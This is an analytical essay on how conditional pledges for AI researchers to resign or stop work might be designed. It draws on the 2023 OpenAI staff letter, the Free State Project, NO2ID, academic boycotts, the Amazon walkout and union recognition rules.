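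With a deposit, the escrow agent already holds the money, so a signer who backed out would have to sue to recover it. Section 356 of the *Restatement* lets a contract fix damages in advance only at a reasonable sum, given the likely or actual loss and how hard it is to prove. Courts treat an unreasonably large sum as a penalty and won't enforce it. The leading English case is *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Makdessi* (2015), in which the UK Supreme Court asked whether a payment was out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. Signers could argue that they had such an interest, because each person who backs out leaves the rest more exposed, but it would be hard to value that interest in money.

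A forfeited deposit may be harder to keep in California, where several frontier labs are based. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts to the extent that they restrain anyone from engaging in a lawful profession. A signer could argue that losing $20,000 for staying in a job is such a restraint. The argument might fail, but a signer who thinks it could succeed has less reason to fear losing the money.

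### Withdrawal and expiry

Withdrawing from a pledge does much less harm before it takes effect than afterwards. If one of 480 signers withdraws while the threshold is 500, the other 479 carry on working and lose nothing, but once the walkout has begun, the others have already left. An organiser could therefore let people withdraw freely until the threshold is reached, and afterwards only for stated reasons, such as serious illness or the loss of a partner's income.

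The stated reasons for backing out need to be fairly narrow. In *No Refund, No Problem*, Jacobson and Spraggon (2025) report an experiment on funding a shared good in which refunds worked relatively poorly when contributors could decide afterward whether to take them. The comparison is loose, because money is easier to return than a career, but if anyone can back out at the last moment, everyone else has a reason to worry.

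An organiser could also ask signers to confirm privately once the count reached the threshold, and start the walkout only if enough of them did. This would screen out many insincere signers before anyone had given anything up, but it would require a surplus of signatures. Suppose the walkout needs 500 confirmations and each signer independently has an 80 per cent chance of confirming. The walkout has about a 2 per cent chance of going ahead with 600 signers, and about a 98 per cent chance with 650. In practice, the same news would sway many signers at once, so no surplus would make the result that certain.

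People's beliefs and circumstances can change after they sign a pledge. Someone who signs at 26 with no dependants may have a mortgage and two children by the time the 500th person signs. If signatures expire after a year unless people renew them, the count will mostly reflect people who are still willing. But renewing is a nuisance, and some willing signers will forget.

A more basic objection is that a binding promise stops people from responding to new facts. Between signing and the trigger, a lab might adopt the safeguards its staff wanted, a government might impose a pause, or a less careful company might take the lead. A researcher who had promised to resign might then do more good by staying. *AI companies' commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, addresses a similar worry about companies by suggesting that they tie their commitments to dangers and warning signs. Researchers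 could do the same, but nobody can list every relevant event in advance. Anthropic's promise to pause also depended on warning signs, and the company still dropped it when circumstances changed.

A signer who has lost their nerve can nearly always point to some new fact to justify backing out. One solution is to let only the group release its members from the pledge. The pledge could end automatically if a government paused the work or the company met the signers' demands, and a two-thirds vote could cancel it for unforeseen reasons. Anyone who disagreed with the vote would have to keep the promise or openly break it. A three-month stoppage has less need of these release rules than a resignation, because someone who learns in the second week that it was a mistake can be back at work by the end of the third month.

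## The OpenAI staff threat to leave in November 2023

In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just fired. This is the closest that staff at any frontier lab have come to a mass conditional pledge to quit. Within two days of the letter, the board agreed to reinstate Altman, and the staff stayed.

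### Five days in November

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company and had no duty to make money for its investors. On Friday 17 November, four of its six members removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his board seat. He and three senior researchers quit that evening.

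Fortune (2023) reported that by Saturday morning Altman and Brockman were pitching a new company to investors. In a 2026 interview with Farnam Street, Brockman described designing this backup company, called Phoenix, at Altman's house. The directors reportedly agreed in principle that day to resign, then let the deadline pass. That night, which the newsletter SemiAnalysis called "the night of a hundred hearts", most employees, including Murati, publicly backed the two men.

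On Sunday Altman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate. The board instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI group. Dozens of employees reportedly announced they were resigning.

The letter circulated on Monday. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed the text when nearly 500 people had signed. Fortune (2023) reported more than 500, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the total at 747 of 770 (97 per cent) by the end of the day. Published counts continued to differ on Tuesday, when Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) reported at least 725. Altman was chief executive again by Wednesday.

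### What the signers threatened

The letter committed its signers to less than the headlines suggested. They wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman's group at Microsoft, but two sentences later wrote more firmly, "We will take this step imminently, unless all current board members resign". They gave no specific date. A signer could read the letter as a promise or as a warning, and anyone who stayed could point to the word "may".

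The signers made three demands, and the board did not fully meet the first:

| Demand | What happened |
|---|---|
| All current directors resign | Three of the four left the board, but Adam D'Angelo stayed |
| Two independent newcomers take the lead on the board (the letter suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd) | Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers joined |
| The board reinstates Altman and Brockman | Both returned to the company, at first without board seats |

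Read literally, the letter's condition for a walkout was met when D'Angelo kept his board seat, but there is no sign that anyone left over it. Signers had the outcome they cared about most, and since the letter named no one to judge whether its demands had been met, each of them could decide that this was close enough. Someone drafting a pledge with several demands would do well to specify which ones are essential.

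### How it differed from an assurance contract

The letter had a red-line trigger, the board's refusal, but no participation trigger, so nothing in the text protected the first 50 signers if nobody else joined them. They had other protection, because they already knew from the hearts employees posted on Saturday that most of their colleagues were on the same side. Posting a heart was far less risky than threatening to resign. On Monday, each new signer could see from the growing public total how many others had signed.

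The signers' names were public. Gulf News reported that they included Murati and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to fire Altman and was now demanding his own resignation from the board. When names are public, an employer can single out the first 20 people to sign a pledge, but once 747 people had signed this letter, the 23 who hadn't were the ones who stood out.

The organisers took no deposits and had no way to punish anyone who backed out, but staff had other jobs available. The letter stated that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft employees angered by plans to hire OpenAI staff* reported that Microsoft's Kevin Scott confirmed this on X. Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Benioff of Salesforce also offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, and extended the offer to employees whose US visas were at risk.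 An organiser of an AI safety pledge would struggle to arrange even a small part of these offers in advance.

Microsoft's offer was less firm than it looked. Current and former OpenAI staff told Business Insider that Microsoft had agreed only verbally to match everyone's pay, according to Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*. One employee doubted that Microsoft would make up for lost OpenAI shares. Matching their pay would also have been awkward for Microsoft, which had laid off more than 10,000 people and frozen salaries earlier that year. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, left the matter open, telling interviewers that the decision was up to OpenAI's management and employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI crumbles in just three days* (2023).

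### The share sale

Many signers stood to gain a lot of money if Altman returned. Thrive Capital and possibly other investors had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to end in early December, the investors had not yet paid, and Fortune (2023) described the deal as almost certain to fail without Altman. Sohail puts the typical equity package at $2 million over four years. An employee halfway through such a package held shares worth about $1 million on paper, and Altman's return was the most likely way to turn them into cash.

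OpenAI's staff stood to gain money if their threat worked, whereas most proposed pledges ask signers to give up money for a result that benefits everyone. A walkout over safety that slowed a lab down would probably make the signers' shares worth less, so the equity that gave OpenAI's staff a reason to sign in 2023 would give them a reason not to sign a safety pledge.

The shares also made free riding less attractive. An OpenAI engineer who stayed while 700 colleagues left for Microsoft would have had a job at an almost empty company and nearly worthless shares. The more colleagues she expected to leave, the less she had to lose by leaving too. A three-month stoppage does not have this effect, because those who keep working lose nothing.

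### Loyalty, pressure and powerful friends

Some people clearly acted out of loyalty, since Brockman and the three researchers quit on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. The directors had also given staff little reason to take their side. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Keach Hagey's reporting for her 2025 book, concludes that the directors failed to persuade executives or employees that Altman should go. In their letter, staff complained that the directors had never supplied written evidence for their allegations.

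In October 2025, in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever confirmed that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, it opened by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared leaks. Hundreds of employees threatened to leave without having seen this memo, the main document supporting the decision to fire Altman. Sutskever and Murati, who had done the most to build the case against him, also signed the letter to bring him back.

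Neither Murati nor Sutskever seems to have signed out of trust in Altman. In recorded testimony played to the jury in May 2026, Murati described him as "creating chaos" and at times deceptive (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Sutskever told the court that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). He had said in his deposition that he wasn't worried that weekend about losing his own shares. That may be true, but at the time of the deposition he still held a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

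Hagey wrote that Sutskever had expected the staff to cheer at the firing. He denied this under oath, but said he hadn't expected them to "feel strongly either way". On either account, a co-founder badly misjudged people he had worked with for years. An outside organiser trying to estimate how many researchers would sign a safety pledge has much less information.

Several people have described pressure to sign. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he refused "despite pressure to do so". He thought the directors should probably resign because they had lost the staff's trust, but he objected that the letter didn't call for an independent board. His objection seems slightly at odds with the letter, which called for two new independent directors, but perhaps he wanted every director to be independent. He named Andrej Karpathy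 and Jan Leike as the most senior people who hadn't signed. Both had left OpenAI by the time of the interview.

In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz was struck by how many non-signers had left within six months, and suspected that many people had signed to protect themselves. Aschenbrenner's account gives this some support. He said that before his dismissal a lawyer questioned him about his team's loyalty to the company and what he had been doing during the board crisis. OpenAI said it fired him over a leak. Departures alone don't show retaliation, though, since people unhappy about Altman's return had their own reasons to leave.

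Altman and Brockman may have done some of the persuading. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, testified that the board heard reports of the two men phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra. This account is second-hand, and the calls may not have been decisive, since employees could already tell where their managers stood from Murati's name on the list.

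### What moved the board

The letter was only one of the pressures on the directors. If the reports of Saturday's talks are right, they had come close to resigning two days before it appeared. According to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, some investors were considering writing their stakes down to zero, apparently to force the directors out. Trading in OpenAI's private shares had dried up on Friday, leaving hundreds of millions of dollars in deals unfinished.

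The directors also looked for a way to carry on without Altman. Sutskever testified that over the weekend they discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over, but that the talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles. By Monday evening the directors had a new chief executive, but almost none of the staff were willing to work for him.

At least one director had already considered that the company might collapse. In their letter, staff accused the board of telling executives that destroying OpenAI "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever confirmed that director Helen Toner had said something to that effect, and remembered her putting it even more directly. Most employers would find a mass resignation much harder to contemplate, which makes this board's retreat notable. But staff, executives, Microsoft and other investors were all demanding much the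 same thing, so nobody can say how much the letter would have achieved alone. Brockman sees Sutskever's public reversal as the turning point. Sutskever announced his regret on Monday morning and signed the letter the same day, so it is hard to separate his effect from that of the other signatories.

### What carries over to a safety pledge

The case is good evidence that researchers at one lab can organise very quickly. About 250 people signed between Neowin's count and the end of Monday, and the dispute lasted five days. The May 2026 proposal calls for a survey and a secure website before anyone signs. Some of that preparation would be unnecessary in a crisis that everyone at a company could see. An organiser could write the text beforehand and wait for such a crisis.

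Much of the speed came from conditions that a safety pledge would lack. The signatories all worked for one company and were reacting to a single event, so they didn't need to check whether a rival's researchers would join them. Nor did they need to hide from their managers, who were signing too. They were defying the board, but it had few people left to carry out any discipline. Researchers who promised to stop capabilities work would be opposing the executives who set their pay, assign their computing power and can fire them.

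Employees who signed a pledge to slow AI development would also have no rival company ready to employ all of them in the same work. They would be agreeing to interrupt that work, and perhaps their careers.

The letter also had the opposite political effect from a pledge to slow the company down. It returned to power a chief executive whom directors had removed partly because they doubted that they could oversee him. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified in 2026 that she had worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. In 2024 the company disbanded both her team and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping future AI systems under human control. Signing the letter therefore did not indicate that a researcher would sign a pledge to slow the company down, and some of the people most likely to sign one, like Leike and Aschenbrenner,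 were among the few who did not sign the letter.

It is unknown how many signers would have left. Current and former employees told Business Insider that the Microsoft plan was a bluff, and one said that nobody wanted to work at Microsoft. But they said this after they had won, when the threat would no longer be tested, and the four people who quit on Friday show that some employees were willing to leave. If the board had held out until the share sale collapsed, some of those who were bluffing might have had little reason to stay.

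## What happened when earlier conditional pledges came due

Nobody found out how many of OpenAI's staff would have left in November 2023, because the board gave way first. In a few other campaigns, the organisers gathered the signatures they needed and told people to act, and it is possible to estimate, sometimes very roughly, how many did.

### Twenty thousand promises to move to New Hampshire

In July 2001 Jason Sorens, a doctoral student at Yale, published an essay urging libertarians to settle in one small state and take it over through elections. He calculated that 20,000 would be enough in a state of under a million people. By September his followers had formed the Free State Project and agreed on a pledge. Signers declared their "solemn intent" to move within five years of the 20,000th signature and to work for smaller government there. The pledge was an assurance contract with no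 deposit, bonus or penalty.

The first people to sign the Free State Project's pledge didn't know which state they were promising to move to, because the pledge left its name blank. In 2003, when there were about 5,000 signers, they voted for New Hampshire. New Hampshire Public Radio's history of the project, *You Asked, We Answered*, describes an early online discussion in which one participant threatened to leave the group if New Hampshire won. An organiser who added or removed AI labs after people had signed would presumably lose some signers in the same way.

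The organisers hoped to reach 20,000 by 2006, but in about 2009 they had only 9,400. At the end of 2012 they were still about 6,000 short and gave themselves two more years. Miscellany Blue's *Jason Sorens lowers the bar*, a post on a blog critical of the project, reported that 16 months later they still needed over 4,300. Sorens then wrote that the statement of intent wasn't a promise. He suggested that people sign if they agreed with the project's philosophy and thought they had a better than 50 per cent chance of being able to move within seven years. Signers didn't have to live in the state full time, either.

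Under that guideline, 20,000 signatures could mean little more than 10,000 movers even if everyone judged their chances of moving correctly. More than a fifth of the signatures came after Sorens proposed it. Sign-ups rose from about 25 a week to nearly 50, although the looser standard may not have been the main reason. The project's president, Carla Gericke, credited social media targeting for many of the signatures in the final months. People who sign after seeing an online advert may well be less committed than those who debated the wording in 2001.

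On 3 February 2016 the Free State Project (2016) announced that it had 20,000 signers and that the move had begun. Almost 2,000 people had already relocated. The first signers had waited more than 14 years, and Sorens told NHPR that most of the few hundred people in the first online discussions were no longer active in any way.

### How many moved

The five years ended in February 2021. There appears to be no published count of how many signers had moved by then. The figures that do exist are hard to reconcile, and nearly all of them come from the project or its founder.

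Kitch (2021), in *When it began, ‘I had no idea what it would look like’*, wrote that there was no precise tally, but that in 2016 the Free State Project had counted 5,223 arrivals. That is more than twice the number the project announced that February. The higher count probably included people who already lived in New Hampshire. In a 2016 interview, Sorens described about 5,000 activists in the state, of whom roughly 2,000 had moved there and 3,000 were already residents. The project welcomed both groups, and at one point advertised more than 4,900 participants "already in New Hampshire", which could describe either group.

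Later figures have the same problem. InsideSources reported in September 2017 that Sorens put the number of movers at 2,000. Either very few people had moved in the 19 months since the trigger or he was repeating an old round number. He didn't expect every signer to come, and the project was spending money to contact those who hadn't. NHPR later put the number of Free Staters in the state at about 4,300 and had heard that as many as 3,000 were natives. That could leave 1,300 movers, fewer than had supposedly arrived before the trigger.

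The count closest to the deadline is 6,232 movers as of May 2022. Subtracting the 1,909 early movers listed on the project's website in 2016 leaves about 4,300, or 24 per cent of the roughly 18,000 signers who hadn't moved by then. But if 3,000 of the 6,232 were natives, only about 1,300 people moved after the trigger, or 7 per cent. If those natives were also among the 20,000 signers, the rate would be nearer 9 per cent, because fewer signers would have had to move.

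Even these estimates may be too high. They count everyone who arrived after the trigger as an original signer, although some probably signed later and an unknown number may never have signed. The project has since made it harder to separate movers who signed from those who didn't, because its current pledge is to "live in" New Hampshire, and Free State Project's *Declare Your Intent* invites both natives and newcomers to sign it. In March 2026 the organisation estimated that between 6,000 and 10,000 people had moved in 25 years, according to the Concord Monitor. The top of that range is half the number the pledge called for.

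The early movers made up about 30 to 60 per cent of everyone who had moved by 2022, depending on how many natives the total includes. They moved without waiting for the assurance that 20,000 others would join them, so the pledge may have worked for them mainly as a way of finding like-minded neighbours. A pledge at the labs might likewise attract people who would eventually have resigned anyway, and an organiser would be wrong to count them as proof that the condition worked.

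The project also ran a smaller campaign. Reason's *Free State Update* reported that 1,000 people had agreed to move within two years, whether or not the other 19,000 ever signed. The project's timeline, *Our History*, credits this "First 1000" campaign with over 400 movers. If all of them had signed the smaller pledge, more than 40 per cent of signers kept it. But only about 450 participants of any kind had moved by around 2009, so the project may have counted everyone who had moved by then.

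Forty per cent would still be much better than the main pledge achieved. Moving was about as hard in both cases, so the nearer date may have helped. But the First 1000 volunteers were presumably the keenest of the 7,500 people who had signed the main pledge by then, and many might have moved early without a second promise.

Moving to another state is hard even for someone who sincerely intends to do it. In his original essay, Sorens warned of leaving friends and family, spells of unemployment and second-choice careers. Free Staters already in New Hampshire helped newcomers find flats and jobs, which must have made moving easier for some, but evidently not easy enough for most of the 20,000 who had pledged.

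The few who came still had considerable influence. By about 2018 they held 17 of the 400 seats in the state's lower house, and they have helped pass laws on subjects from nano-breweries to drug overdoses. Each new arrival could vote, campaign or run for office without waiting for the rest. A walkout depends more on people acting together, because those who have already left a lab can't comfortably wait for others to follow.

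### NO2ID's ten pounds

A British pledge to resist identity cards got all the signers it needed in about a month. In 2005 the government planned to introduce the cards and link them to a national database. Phil Booth, national coordinator of the campaign group NO2ID, posted the pledge on PledgeBank, a website where people promised to do something if enough others promised too. According to the Liberal Democrats' *So Close* (2005), signers promised not to register for a card and to give £10 towards a legal defence fund, "but only if 10000 other people" did the same.

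By 14 July more than 9,700 people had signed, and The Register's *No2ID pledge reaches 10,000 signature goal* (2005) reported four days later that the total had passed 10,000. The fund was for people prosecuted for refusing to register. The Liberal Democrats said in their notice that over £97,000 had already "been raised", but at that point nobody had paid or owed anything.

NO2ID started a second, identical pledge to double the number of people committed to resisting, but it attracted little interest. The first 10,000 signers may have included most of the strong opponents of the cards whom the campaign could easily reach. A quick start is therefore a poor predictor of how large a pledge will grow.

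The pledge met its condition in July 2005, but Booth didn't ask for the money until November 2007. By then Parliament had passed the Identity Cards Act, and the government was preparing to use its new powers. Sharp (2007), in *Call in the Pledge*, reproduced the appeal and expected it to raise about £110,000, which implies around 11,000 signers. The organisers had in effect added a second condition, their own judgement of when the fund was needed. That was sensible, since a legal defence fund has little use before there is a law. But a signer reading the pledge in 2005 couldn't have known that they would be asked to pay 28 months later.

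The appeal raised more than £40,000 in its first fortnight, about 36 per cent of the expected total. If every donor had signed the pledge and gave exactly £10, just over 4,000 people paid. But some may have given more, and people who hadn't signed could also contribute, so the share of signers who paid in those two weeks could be below 36 per cent. More money probably came in later, but there seems to be no final figure for how many signers paid.

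Some of the rest may never have received the request. Booth sent it by email, and a post on an internet forum warned people who had changed their address since 2005 that they might have missed it and suggested they send a cheque to a London postal address instead. An AI pledge that took years to fill would have the same problem, especially since signers who gave a work address might have left the lab.

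Most signers never had to keep the harder half of the promise, refusing to register, because Parliament abolished the cards and the database in 2010, after a change of government. Nobody knows how many of the 10,000 would have refused. A Home Office minister praised NO2ID's part in ending the scheme, and the threat of mass refusal may have helped end it. But a £10 payment is very weak evidence that a signer would have risked a penalty, just as an AI researcher's donation to a hardship fund would be weak evidence that the researcher would resign.

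### Two boycotts by scientists

In 2001 nearly 34,000 scientists signed an open letter drafted by Harold Varmus, Patrick Brown and Michael Eisen, the biomedical researchers who founded the Public Library of Science. They wanted journals to make research papers free to read and reuse within six months of publication. Signers pledged that, from September that year, they would publish in, edit, review for and personally subscribe to only journals that had agreed.

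The letter had no minimum number of signers. It called for a boycott of any journal that hadn't complied by the deadline, which makes it closer to a red-line pledge. Few journals complied, so the signers should have begun boycotting most of the leading journals in their fields. By most accounts, the great majority of signers carried on as before. Nobody seems to have counted how many kept the pledge. That would mean checking the publications, reviews and subscriptions of 34,000 people, and reviews and subscriptions aren't public.

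The pledge was hard for signers to keep because young scientists needed papers in well-known journals to get jobs and grants, and there were few acceptable alternatives. The founders responded by creating some, and their first journal appeared in October 2003, two years after the pledge came due. It let scientists act on their views with less damage to their careers.

Independent researchers have measured the follow-through rate in only one of these cases, a later boycott of the publisher Elsevier. In January 2012, after a blog post by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, academics began signing a public statement called the Cost of Knowledge to protest Elsevier's prices and practices. Each signer could promise not to publish in its journals, not to review for them, not to do editorial work for them, or any combination of the three. The promise was unconditional, so it took effect at once however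 many people signed.

Four years later, Heyman, Moors and Storms checked what signers had published since. Of those who had promised not to publish with Elsevier, 38 per cent had done so anyway. At most 62 per cent had kept their word, and that figure slightly overstates compliance because it includes academics who published nothing at all. Heyman and colleagues estimated that only about 5,000 of the more than 16,000 signers were clearly avoiding Elsevier by publishing elsewhere.

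More than a third of these signers broke the promise, even though anyone could look up their names and papers, so publicity alone evidently isn't enough to make people keep a pledge. Some may have had little say in where they published, for instance because a co-author chose the journal. Others may have felt that the boycott had already achieved something, since within weeks of its launch Elsevier dropped its support for a US bill that would have limited public access to government-funded research. A lab employee who had stopped capabilities work could find similar reasons to start again, such as a new safety policy or a colleague who needed help on a joint project.

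### The Amazon walkout

On 31 May 2023, Amazon office workers held a lunchtime walkout over the company's climate record, recent layoffs and an order to return to the office. The organisers had reportedly said they would go ahead only if at least 1,000 employees signed up. By their count, more than 1,900 signed up worldwide, about 900 of them in Seattle.

The organisers afterwards put attendance at about 1,000 in Seattle, more than had signed up there, and 2,000 worldwide. Amazon put the Seattle crowd at about 300, a third of those who had signed up. Both sides had an interest in the number, and the truth could easily lie in between. The worldwide figure is even harder to check, because nobody can see whether an employee at home has stopped work for an hour.

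The Amazon case is the closest of these to a walkout at an AI lab, because colleagues at one technology company made the pledge and their employer was the target. But taking part required very little, since an employee could attend and be back at a desk that afternoon. Amazon also had something like 350,000 corporate and technical staff worldwide, so it could carry on almost as usual.

### What went with keeping the promise

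The cases differ in nearly every respect that might matter:

| Promise | Threshold | Reached? | Delay before action | Cost of acting | Follow-through | Quality of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to New Hampshire | 20,000 signers | Yes, in 2016 | Up to 14 years before the trigger, then five years to move | A new home and often a new job | Perhaps 7 to 24% of those who hadn't already moved | Poor, from the project's own figures |
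| Move early ("First 1000") | None, though 1,000 was the target | Target reached | Up to two years | The same | About 40% at best | Poor, and may include other movers |
| Give NO2ID £10 | 10,000 others | Yes, in 2005 | 28 months | £10 | About 36% of the expected money in two weeks | Fair for money, poor for people |
| Refuse an identity card | 10,000 others | Yes, in 2005 | Most signers never had to act | Possible legal penalties | Unknown | None |
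| Boycott closed journals (2001) | None; the trigger was journals' policies | Most journals missed the deadline | Months | Fewer places to publish | Unknown, apparently low | None |
| Stop publishing with Elsevier (2012) | None | Not applicable | None | Fewer places to publish | At most 62% over four years | Good, from publication records |
| Walk out at Amazon | Reportedly 1,000 sign-ups | Yes, by the organisers' count | Probably days | About an hour, and some risk of annoying a manager | From 33% to over 100% in Seattle | Disputed |

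Delay seems to make people less likely to keep their pledges. The New Hampshire pledge took the longest to fill and had the lowest measured rate of follow-through, and even a £10 donation was hard to collect after 28 months. People seem to have kept their promises more often when they had to act at once or within two years. During a long wait, people may change their minds, start families, lose touch with the organisers or forget that they signed. But the New Hampshire pledge was also the hardest to keep, so we can't tell how much of its shortfall was due to the wait.

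How much a pledge demands clearly matters too, but the relationship isn't simple. The First 1000 may have kept their pledges at the same rate as NO2ID's signers did in the first fortnight, despite promising to move house rather than send £10. The most likely explanation is the kind of people who signed. Someone prepared to volunteer for an early move has already thought about jobs and housing, while a person can sign an online pledge against identity cards in under a minute. A high rate among a few hundred enthusiasts is therefore no guide to how the next few thousand recruits would behave.

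The two scientific boycotts suggest that people are more likely to keep a pledge when they have good alternatives. Mathematicians who gave up Elsevier's journals in 2012 could still choose among many respectable ones, whereas the biologists of 2001 had promised to avoid nearly all of theirs. The difference in follow-through fits this explanation, but without a count for 2001 we can't say how large that difference was. Frontier researchers who promised to stop capabilities work everywhere would be more like the biologists, unless their labs let them move to safety work or an outside employer offered them a comparable job.

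Broken pledges were also much easier to detect in some campaigns than in others. Anyone can find a paper in an Elsevier journal and see who wrote it, but a libertarian who stayed in Texas could break the New Hampshire pledge without anyone noticing. Elsevier's critics kept their pledge at a higher rate, but it was also easier to keep and took effect immediately, so the difference can't be attributed to detection alone. None of these campaigns took deposits, so they provide no evidence on whether having money at stake would have led more people to keep their pledges.

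### How far this applies to AI researchers

Seven promises is a small sample, and people remember these because they attracted many signatures or a lot of press. Most conditional pledges probably never reach their threshold, so there is no follow-through to count. The organisers also chose whom to approach, and the signers chose whether to join, so the rates describe a few unusual groups.

AI researchers might be more likely to keep their pledges. They would often know the other signers as colleagues and friends, while most of the New Hampshire signers were strangers to each other. Some also believe that their work could kill everyone, which is a much stronger reason to act than a dislike of publishers' prices. But they might also be less likely to follow through, because resigning could cost them hundreds of thousands of dollars, and some could lose the right to remain in the country. A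 three-month stoppage is a bigger commitment than the Amazon lunch-hour walkout and a smaller one than a permanent move, and none of the cases here is closely comparable.

The measured rates at least give an organiser some idea of how far a signature count might overstate turnout. Suppose a walkout at the five invented labs needs 500 people to be effective. If 62 per cent of signers followed through, as in the Elsevier boycott, the organiser would need about 810 signatures. At 24 per cent, the highest estimate for New Hampshire, the organiser would need more than 2,080. The five labs have fewer researchers than that, so the walkout would fall short even if all of them signed.

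## Union cards and strike votes as conditional commitments

The Free State Project and NO2ID had to find and count their own signers and follow up with them. Unions do similar work under government rules, and a public body does the counting at some stages.

A union drive has a series of thresholds. Employees first sign cards or join the union. If enough of them do, they get a vote on whether the employer must bargain with the union. A union that wins can later ask its members to vote on a strike. Signing a card doesn't commit anyone to stop work, so the initial commitment is much smaller than a pledge to quit.

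### Cards and elections in the United States

In most American union drives, employees begin by quietly collecting signatures on cards that authorise the union to bargain for them. Once 30 per cent of the proposed bargaining unit (the group the union would represent) have signed, the union can petition the National Labor Relations Board for an election. The board's staff check the cards without showing them to the employer. If a majority of those who vote choose the union, the employer must bargain with it on behalf of the whole unit, including the people who voted no.

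At one of the five invented labs, 120 of the 400 researchers would be enough for a petition. Organisers commonly want cards from 60 to 70 per cent of the unit before filing, because employers usually campaign against the union before the vote and some signers change their minds. Suppose 260 people (65 per cent) sign, but a quarter of them vote no, as does everyone who didn't sign. The union gets 195 votes out of 400 and loses. If 280 sign and a quarter of them again vote no, it wins with 210.

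Unions are rare in American tech. Steinhorn cites official figures showing that 3.7 per cent of workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to one. Tech Policy Press' *Tech workers are fighting against Silicon Valley's AI push* lists the largest tech unions as one at the University of California, with about 2,100 members, and the New York Times Tech Guild, with over 700. The Guild asked the Times for recognition in 2021 and won an election by 404 votes to 88 in March 2022. It struck for a week in November 2024 and agreed its first contract that December. Lab employees who expect dangerous models within a year or two might find that process far too slow.

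### Recognition in Britain

A British union seeking recognition first writes to the employer, which has ten working days to respond. If the employer offers talks, the two sides get another 20 working days, which they can extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). If the talks fail, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), a state body that decides recognition disputes.

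The CAC checks that at least 10 per cent of the proposed unit belong to the union, a figure ministers can lower to as little as 2 per cent. It also checks that the unit makes sense as a group. If most of the unit are already members, it normally orders recognition without a ballot. Otherwise it arranges one.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 made it easier for unions to win recognition from April 2026. Unions applying for recognition no longer have to show that most of the bargaining unit would probably favour it. They now win the ballot with a majority of voters, whereas before they also needed yes votes from at least 40 per cent of the whole unit.

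For one invented lab with 400 researchers, the main rules in the two countries compare as follows:

| Step | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Support needed to apply | Cards from 30% (120 people) | Union membership of 10% (40 people) |
| Yes votes needed if 300 people vote | 151 | 151 |
| What the employer must then bargain over | Pay, hours and other conditions of employment | Pay, hours and holidays |
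| Vote needed for a strike | Whatever the union's own rules require | A majority of yes votes, on a turnout of at least 50% |

Employers and unions often argue over who belongs in the bargaining unit, just as pledge organisers have to decide who is in the eligible pool. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) reports that the two sides failed to agree on management representation for the Wikimedia Foundation's UK staff. The Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) scheduled a hearing for 29 October and expected to decide by 20 November.

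British unions also run something close to an escrow. Employees who sign Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* give their name and job title. Unite and its partner, the Communication Workers Union (CWU), promise to share the list only with the CAC or Acas, the state conciliation service, and never with Google. They also ask people who belong to both unions to say so, so that no one is counted twice. But the unions can read the names and use them to see where in the company they have support, so signers have to trust them as they would any escrow agent.

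### What a strike vote commits people to

A strike vote comes closer to a pledge to stop work. In December 2026 the Public and Commercial Services Union (PCS), which represents British civil servants, finished asking members at dozens of employers, including Acas, "Are you prepared to take part in strike action?" According to PCS's *Ballot results December 2026* (2026), 357 of the 634 eligible voters at Acas (56 per cent) took part, and they backed a strike by 262 votes to 91.

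The 91 people who voted against the strike helped make it lawful, because if they hadn't voted, turnout would have been 42 per cent and the ballot would have failed. At the Attorney General's Office, two of the four people entitled to vote did so, both in favour, which was just enough to meet the turnout requirement. If a red-line pledge let signers vote on whether the company had crossed the line and set a minimum turnout, "no" votes could likewise help the "yes" side win.

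PCS also asked about industrial action short of a strike, such as refusing overtime. At Acas, 301 people were willing to do that, 39 more than were willing to strike. Some employees will evidently promise a less demanding action but not a strike, though the gap is smaller than one might expect.

A yes vote allows union leaders to call a strike but doesn't oblige them to call one, or oblige the people who cast it to strike. British law forbids unions to discipline members who work through a strike. American unions can fine members who cross a picket line, but members can avoid the fine by resigning from the union first. Unions therefore have the same problem as pledge organisers in getting people to follow through, and rely heavily on loyalty and on colleagues noticing who joins the strike.

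Strikes are less common than votes to strike. In the mid-2000s, British unions won several hundred strike ballots a year, while official statistics recorded fewer than 200 stoppages a year. One stoppage can follow several ballots, so these figures don't give the exact share of yes votes that led to a strike, but many clearly did not.

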